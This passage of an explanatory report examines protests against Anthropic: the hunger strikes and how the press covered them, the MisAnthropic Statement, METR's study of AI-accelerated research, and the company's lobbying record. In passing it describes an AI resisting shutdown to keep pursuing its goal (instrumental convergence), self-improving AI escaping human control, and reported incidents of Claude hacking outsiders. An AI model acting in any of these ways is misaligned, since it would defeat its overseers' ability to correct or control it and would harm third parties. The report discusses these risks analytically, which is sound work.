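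Coverage of Callender's fast shows how such an error can spread. A day after Ferreira and TechSpot miscounted the days, InternetUA still reported that he was on his third. It had taken the story from another Ukrainian site and credited a site called 88Z AI, which TechSpot had also linked to. Davis found the story through Ferreira's outlet, Tom's Hardware, but gave the correct day, apparently after checking Callender's own posts.

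Many of the other reports were also second-hand. TechSpot's 2025 story drew on Business Insider, Futurism's March report used quotations from local reporters, and EconoTimes relied on KQED. This means there was less original reporting than one would expect from the number of articles, and fewer people could have caught a mistake.

Misreporting what the protesters wanted does more harm than getting a day count wrong. Futurism reported that the marchers in March were calling for "a complete stop to AI development", but Trazzi was asking each company to pause only if the others did. The San Francisco Standard wrote in its headline that the 2025 strikers were calling for "an end to AI", which none of them had demanded. Both mistakes made the protesters easier to dismiss, because hardly anyone thinks companies will give up AI altogether.

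Davis also misdescribed instrumental convergence, which Callender wanted Anthropic to explain to its users, as the idea that AI can achieve its goals in unanticipated ways. This omits that even an AI with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. That possibility is one of the main reasons the protesters think an AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it.

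### Whether the argument got through

The coverage conveyed the protesters' conclusion much better than their reasons for it. Campbell quoted Trazzi on extinction but did not explain how an AI would get from improving itself to killing people. La Vie Zine defined recursive self-improvement in a sentence and quoted Watts's memorable complaint that AI is "regulated less than making a pizza", which doesn't explain the danger either.

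AFP took its headline from the chant "Ban RSI, we don't want to die!", keeping the fear of death but leaving out the demand to ban RSI. This was probably sensible, since few readers would know what RSI means, but it suggests that the protesters picked a demand that is hard to report.

Some reporters conveyed the activists' argument better. On day 9 Wilkins quoted Reichstadter saying that the companies had no "practical roadmap for how to control that power once they build it", which is the core of the argument. TechSpot's story about Callender has a joking tone, but it describes instrumental convergence correctly and explains that each improved AI could be better at making the next improvement. Callender deserves some of the credit because he had put the argument into his demands, so a reporter who described the warning label he wanted had to mention some of his reasons.

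The reports rarely explained why the protesters had chosen Anthropic. Wilkins conceded on day 9 that it "might seem like an odd choice", but argued that Dario Amodei, beneath his "adult-in-the-room schtick", expected something like AGI soon and was expanding fast to build it. In November 2026 KQED quoted Phoebe Thomas Sorgen's claim that Anthropic was closest to self-improving AI. The day before, Raemon (2026) had given more specific reasons in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, including that Anthropic was pushing OpenAI towards self-improving AI and lobbying for weak regulation. Combs's report on the statement came closer to the complaint about lobbying, claiming in its summary that Anthropic had retreated on regulation promises.

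There appear to be no published polls of public opinion about the protests at Anthropic, and no known studies of what readers learned from the coverage. La Vie Zine reported that some drivers honked in support and that a construction worker shook his fist and told the protesters to get a job.

The largest audience figure is for Coxon's posts about his resignation, which reportedly reached 100 million views. Lichtenberg pointed out that others had said the same thing before. But Coxon had built AI systems himself, so his readers learned at once that someone who understood the technology was afraid of it. Most reports on the hunger strikes had left readers unsure whether anyone who understood it was.

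## Should the more cautious company be a target?

Most people arguing about the protests at Anthropic agreed that AI could kill everyone, but they disagreed about whether a company that shares this fear makes the world safer by building frontier models itself. In November 2026 the argument spread well beyond the forums where it started, when the MisAnthropic Statement attracted hundreds of signatures in two days, some from people who want AI built as fast as possible.

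### Why start with the company that might listen

When Reichstadter began his fast in 2025, one LessWrong commenter argued that Anthropic might be a better place for it than OpenAI because many Anthropic employees care about safety. A hunger strike at their entrance should therefore cause more argument inside the company than it would elsewhere. The commenter cited as a precedent SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The commenter believed that the main pressures on Anthropic over the bill had come from its own worried employees and from Amazon, one of its biggest investors.

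The commenter also thought that Amodei had more to lose by treating a hunger striker badly, because he had presented himself as the lab chief who had done the most to warn the public. They thought a meeting with Anthropic's leaders was more likely than one with OpenAI's, and that OpenAI would probably have removed Reichstadter sooner because of Stop AI's earlier actions there. They also thought a strike that began at one company might spread to others.

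Only the last of these predictions clearly came true, when Trazzi sat down outside DeepMind four days later. Reichstadter got no meeting, and Amodei avoided looking inconsistent by leaving him alone. Employees may have argued about the strike without anyone outside hearing of it.

Someone who admires Anthropic could accept all these reasons, since they concern where pressure is likely to work rather than who deserves it. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the labs' safety practices, thought Anthropic was the best frontier lab on safety. He wrote a list of requests called *Asks for Anthropic* because he thought Anthropic was the most likely to listen to him. A list for any other lab, he wrote, would include most of the same requests "plus lots more". Two and a half days later he added that publishing the list had been a poor use of everyone's attention.

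### The charge that its reputation does harm

Mikhail Samin opposed Reichstadter's fast, which he had called "vibe-protesting", but he had no wish to protect Anthropic. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, he wrote that dozens of people who would refuse to help make models more capable at OpenAI or Google DeepMind do that work at Anthropic because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier. If they are wrong, as Samin believes, Anthropic's reputation is bringing skilled people into the race who would otherwise have stayed out. He thinks OpenAI once used its nonprofit structure in the same way.

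Samin also complained that Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, talks about alignment in public but differs little from OpenAI's lobbyists when he talks to officials about existential risk. Outsiders can't check what he says in private meetings. If Samin is right, the damage could be considerable, because a legislator will dismiss OpenAI's complaint that a safety bill is too strict as self-interest but hear the same complaint from Anthropic as expert advice.

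In November 2025 Samin published a long essay arguing that nobody should trust Anthropic's leaders. He reported that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had understood from Amodei that the company would not push the frontier. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had a similar conversation in 2022 and came away believing that Anthropic would build strong models for research but release only second-best ones. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Some employees later said that the company had never made an explicit commitment. That may be true, as no written promise has come to light. Still, several people misunderstood Amodei in the same way, and the misunderstanding was convenient for a company seeking their support.

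Another forum essay argued that Anthropic's founders had already sped up the field twice, first by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first big funding round, agreed that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI invests in it, but he thought the founders could easily have raised the money from ordinary venture capitalists. Wei Dai, a computer scientist well known on the forum, had declined to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

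In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote that he was not sure whether it is wrong to build something that threatens everyone if you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he was sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that supposedly make it necessary, and he thought Amodei was failing in this duty. Soares wrote that when the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to Jacob Coxon's resignation.

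Soares's argument is harder to answer than Samin's because Soares accepts Anthropic's excuse that it has to race. A company that races only for that reason should presumably use much of its money and credibility to get everyone to stop. Amodei's essays and his call for a law are partial steps towards this, but he also rejects a general pause, the change Soares most wants.

### The case for leaving Anthropic alone

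The activists' marches drew only a couple of hundred people, and protesting at Anthropic takes time they could spend at a company with weaker safeguards. This objection has less force against Trazzi's marches, which visited several companies on the same day, than against a month-long fast outside one company. It also conflicts with the commenter's reason for choosing Anthropic, since xAI and Meta seem much less likely to listen. Activists have to weigh how badly a company behaves against how likely it is to change.

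A second objection is that the protests punish honesty. The blogger awestover admitted having been too critical of Anthropic. The blogger considers it incoherent for Amodei to build AI while believing it has perhaps a 25% chance of causing something close to extinction. But people often arrive at true beliefs before they act on them. A person attacked for the mismatch can fix it by changing the belief, which is far easier than giving up the company. The blogger would rather have AI companies run by incoherent people with true beliefs than by people who see no danger.

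The protesters quoted Anthropic's essay on self-improving AI, its prospectus, and a study by outsiders whom it had let into the company. A rival that had measured nothing and let no outsiders in would have given them much less to quote. But Anthropic's candour also helps it recruit, so criticism is not the only consequence its leaders consider.

Anthropic was also attacked by people who thought it worried too much about AI. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump lashed out at the company in September 2026 while resisting calls for a slowdown. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, a Trump adviser, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", that is, of frightening the government into rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Another critic blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI. If activists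 who fear AI attack Anthropic too, its leaders may conclude that warning people wins them no support from either side.

Some people also worry about losing allies inside Anthropic, which employs many people who came to AI because of its dangers. One of them, Carlsmith, described in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* moving from a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character. An employee who had joined in 2021 replied to the essay about Anthropic's founders, calling it one-sided and uncharitable. He also said he would quit if the company crossed certain lines he had written down beforehand. Critics need to persuade people like him, but this essay seems to have made him defensive.

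In October 2026, however, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. When Coxon resigned, he had also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). If they are right, a protest that drives safety-minded people out does some good. But it also removes the reason for protesting at Anthropic in particular. The LessWrong commenter was counting on employees who would listen to a man at the door, and once they leave, Anthropic is no easier to influence than any other company.

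### What a weaker Anthropic would mean

Anthropic's defenders most often argue that if the company slowed down, somebody worse would get to superintelligence first. A commenter on one of the forum essays thought it "insane" to leave the frontier to people who didn't care about the risk in exchange for a little more time. Samin asked what positive difference it makes if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have.

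Both sides can be right given their own estimates of the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, and that protests and bad publicity cut this to 30%, with rivals gaining the difference. Suppose also that the disruption slows the whole race enough to reduce the danger by one twentieth, whoever wins.

| Chance of catastrophe if Anthropic wins | If a rival wins | Overall chance without the protests | Overall chance with them |
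|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 12.8% | 13.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 26.0% | 25.7% |
| 90% | 92% | 91.2% | 86.8% |

In the first row, Anthropic is ten times safer than its rivals, so weakening it does harm even though the race slows. In the last row, its caution hardly matters, and almost any delay is worthwhile. Amodei's view is close to the first row and Samin's to the last. In the middle row, the harm from weakening Anthropic and the benefit of slowing the race nearly cancel out, which may be why people who agree on most things can disagree so strongly about whether to target the company.

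If weakening Anthropic does not slow the race at all, the protests do harm in every row, though very little in the last. So whether the protests help depends a good deal on whether Anthropic is speeding up the rest of the field.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, its critics published a three-sentence text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It notes that Anthropic itself says AI that builds better AI might escape human control or give a few people too much power, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

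The Future of Life Institute, whose president and chair both signed, quoted a different ending on the same day. In its version, the signatories say "we must curb Anthropic's political influence" and reject the company's bid for "technological dominance". The institute may have used an earlier draft. The difference is small, but those who signed the published text did not agree to curb anyone's political influence.

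The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit run by Dan Hendrycks, was behind the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says only that it "joined" a coalition. But Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that the centre organised the statement, and the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre. A week later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the effort.

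About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, a report for the Swiss site Watson. By 24 November, more than 1,000 had signed. The website displays about ninety signatories, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. The leaders of PauseAI and PauseAI US signed, as did David Krueger, Soares and Samin.

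Other signatories included Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement under the name Beff Jezos; George Hotz, who also wants AI built quickly; and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but recognise the danger of a company that convinces itself its own dominance is good for everyone.

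The statement's wording made this alliance possible. An accelerationist can read "self-serving regulation" as a complaint that Anthropic wants too many rules, while Krueger can read it as saying Anthropic wants too few. The statement does not ask for a pause or make any demand that Anthropic could meet. That helped it attract famous signatories, but a legislator who wanted to act on it would not know whether to pass a stricter law or a looser one. Some signatories also have commercial reasons to dislike Anthropic. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

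### Who didn't sign

Hendrycks said that some groups agreed with the statement in private but were afraid to sign it. This is plausible but hard to check, because a group that is afraid to sign will usually be afraid to say so. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, Max Tegmark described a similar case, in which an employee of a leading company told him he would have signed a 2025 statement against building superintelligence if not for the effect on his career. People on the forums have also said that criticising Anthropic feels a little risky to anyone who depends on grants, because important funders of AI safety work have been close to the company.

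People also refuse to sign statements they agree with for reasons other than fear. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* answers objections from alignment researchers who wanted a ban but declined to sign a statement calling for one. The MisAnthropic Statement gave such people more to object to. Someone might accept all three of its sentences but not want to appear beside Verdon, or might think it unfair to name one company when the others are worse.

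Few if any of those who declined have publicly explained why. The website does not list Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton or Stuart Russell, and it presumably would if they had signed. They may have refused, or they may never have been asked.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that Samin's essay told readers very little by calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" without saying what he was comparing it with, such as other labs or companies in general. Ngo disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, but his objection doesn't depend on that. It applies equally well to the statement's phrase "not a safe AI company". If the phrase means that Anthropic can't show its future systems will be safe, it is true, but it is also true of all its competitors. If it means that Anthropic is less safe than they are, most of the available evidence suggests the opposite.

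According to its introduction, the statement names only Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company and uses that reputation to get ahead. That is a complaint about misleading people, and it would be fair even if Anthropic were the safest company. The word "quietly" is only half fair, as it was when Stop the AI Race used it to describe the February 2026 policy change.

### Does Anthropic speed up its rivals?

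The best evidence about Anthropic's speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was accelerating research at the company. They looked at internal performance data, computing budgets, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace.

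METR was confident that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. If the pace has doubled, AI's help alone would have raised it by roughly 80%.

The estimate is very uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, so the pace may have barely changed or nearly tripled. It falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included, in which case AI's help would have added only about a third. Other labs may have sped up less than Anthropic, or Anthropic may have been behind them and partly catching up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't easily judge for themselves.

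Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises that threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a milder conclusion about earlier models. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

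The Future of Life Institute cited METR's finding as evidence against Anthropic, and the finding does support the claim that the company is racing. But METR measured Anthropic's own speed, and there is only indirect evidence for the activists' stronger claim that Anthropic makes the other AI companies go faster too.

Some of the evidence favours Anthropic. It held back the first Claude in 2022, and ChatGPT set off the boom. When Anthropic released Claude 3, a commenter on *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* argued that a model slightly better than GPT-4 on a few selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out, would hardly accelerate the race. Another replied that competitors' beliefs about a new model are often what matters, even if the real advance is modest. Anthropic also said it redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping other developers, although it would have had a commercial reason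 to do that anyway.

The replying commenter's point has become stronger since. In 2024 Anthropic was roughly level with OpenAI. By the autumn of 2026, according to Tegmark, it was telling investors that self-improving AI was a competitive advantage. A rival that reads this, along with METR's finding that the pace had doubled, learns that automating research works, even without seeing the redacted details. It would be surprising if no competitor had responded. Amodei himself accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

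Anthropic probably speeds up its rivals, and more so now than when Reichstadter began his protest outside its office, but nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI and Google had money, talent and good reasons to automate their research even without Anthropic's example, so removing one competitor may have less effect than the activists hope.

### Does pressure work better on a company that cares?

In the two fasts of 2025, Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic, the company with the better reputation, while Trazzi and Sheremet sat outside one with a weaker claim to be run by people worried about extinction. Both chief executives ignored the strikers. Trazzi found some sympathetic employees, and Reichstadter, as far as is known, found none. This is weak evidence, because the strikers' demands differed and Trazzi knew many people in AI safety, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic is easier to influence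 with a hunger strike.

Other kinds of pressure have been more effective. According to Samin's essay, Anthropic gave up secret non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements after the public criticised OpenAI for similar ones. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, published nine criticisms of the company. They included its deals for $500 billion of computing and a letter telling Congress that incidents of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of misconfiguration, an explanation Anthropic later withdrew.

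Amodei replied to Calvin at length, and Mowshowitz (2026) reprinted the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the nine matters better, defended two changes to its safety policies as necessary, and called the other four ordinary business. Amodei also thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size "didn't get harshly criticized basically every day". Reichstadter had asked for a similar explanation and did not get one.

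Calvin and Reichstadter differed in ways that may explain this. Calvin named specific decisions that Anthropic could have made differently, and many of its employees would have read his post. Reichstadter told the company that its whole business was indefensible, which Amodei could hardly have conceded in part. A company that cares about its reputation for caution seems to answer people who threaten that reputation with specific criticisms. But Anthropic's concessions concerned letters, clauses and wording, not anything central, and it kept the changes to its policy on pausing.

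If this is right, the 2025 commenter was correct that Anthropic's employees and leaders are unusually sensitive to criticism about safety, but a hunger strike may have been a poor way to use that sensitivity. The MisAnthropic Statement falls between the two approaches. Anthropic's staff respect some of its signatories, but it is only three sentences long and gives Amodei no particular decision to defend or regret.

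### Does Anthropic still behave differently?

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a new edition of its AI Safety Index, in which seven independent experts graded nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first, leading in five of the six areas. The panel criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a girls' school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system.

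Anthropic's lead is weak evidence that it is safe enough. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reports that the industry as a whole failed on existential threats, the area the protesters care about. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a review from the same week, probably the one AFP covered, found that leading companies had backed away from some of their safety protocols. A company can therefore stay at the top of the ranking while it gets worse, as long as the others do too.

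The institute that publishes the index also condemned Anthropic in November. This looks odd but isn't inconsistent, because a company can be the best of nine and still be doing something the institute thinks nobody should do. It also makes the ranking more believable, since the publisher had no obvious wish to flatter Anthropic. (Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, is an investor in the company, but its president and chair are plainly hostile to it.)

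Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute doubts that Anthropic was ever much better. In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that it has always focused on distant catastrophes at the expense of present harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The same report mentions that people have used Claude for fraud and to steal data from the Mexican government. Her objection would not persuade most of the protesters, who also consider catastrophe the main danger, but it shows that safety rankings depend on which harms are counted.

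Anthropic's record with outside evaluators is mixed. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. Three days after that report, Amodei called for evaluators inside every frontier company. But Anthropic did let METR review its February risk report, and METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Anthropic then allowed METR to do a much deeper study, and METR published conclusions that Anthropic's critics were bound to use. If Anthropic were interested only in looking safe, it would probably have found a friendlier reviewer.

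On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause costs Anthropic sales and protects the public from misuse. It does less to address the danger that brought the protesters to Howard Street, because the company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one after a 14-day wait.

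### The record on legislation

The charge that Anthropic blunts regulation is easier to test than most, because bills and letters are public. The Future of Life Institute complains that Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 until legislators removed key provisions. According to Samin, Anthropic had opposed creating an independent agency and letting the state enforce the law before any harm occurred. OpenAI opposed even the weakened version, while Anthropic eventually wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. Both the critics and the defenders have a point, because Anthropic was the most supportive of the big developers but also helped weaken the bill, which OpenAI's opposition had not done.

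In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, a narrower California law based mainly on transparency. Amodei told Calvin that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when AI regulation was unpopular. He also listed other costly decisions, including strict safeguards against biological weapons, which turn away some legitimate customers, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought circumstances had left it little choice in several cases.

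The federal bill that leaked in October 2026 is worse for Anthropic's reputation. Calvin complained that it would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the main bill before Congress in some ways and weaker in others. He thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have displaced so much state law. This is roughly what Samin had warned about. A trusted company's draft that replaces state laws with something weaker could do more damage than a distrusted company's open opposition.

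Sacks thinks Anthropic wants far too much regulation. He and the Future of Life Institute could both be right that it prefers rules it can accept, but their views of its lobbying's effect are incompatible. On the three bills, Anthropic has usually wanted more regulation than its main competitors and less than the activists. Whether its lobbying helps depends on what would have passed without it. If legislators would otherwise have adopted the activists' version, Anthropic has done harm, but after the veto of SB 1047 it seems more likely that they would have adopted nothing.

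Mowshowitz concluded that a company can be the best available option and still be insufficient, and most of the evidence on Anthropic's conduct fits that description. That evidence rebuts the claim that Anthropic is no different from its rivals, but it doesn't settle whether to protest there. The activists and Anthropic's defenders disagree about how much being better matters if nobody yet knows how to control what all of these companies are trying to build.
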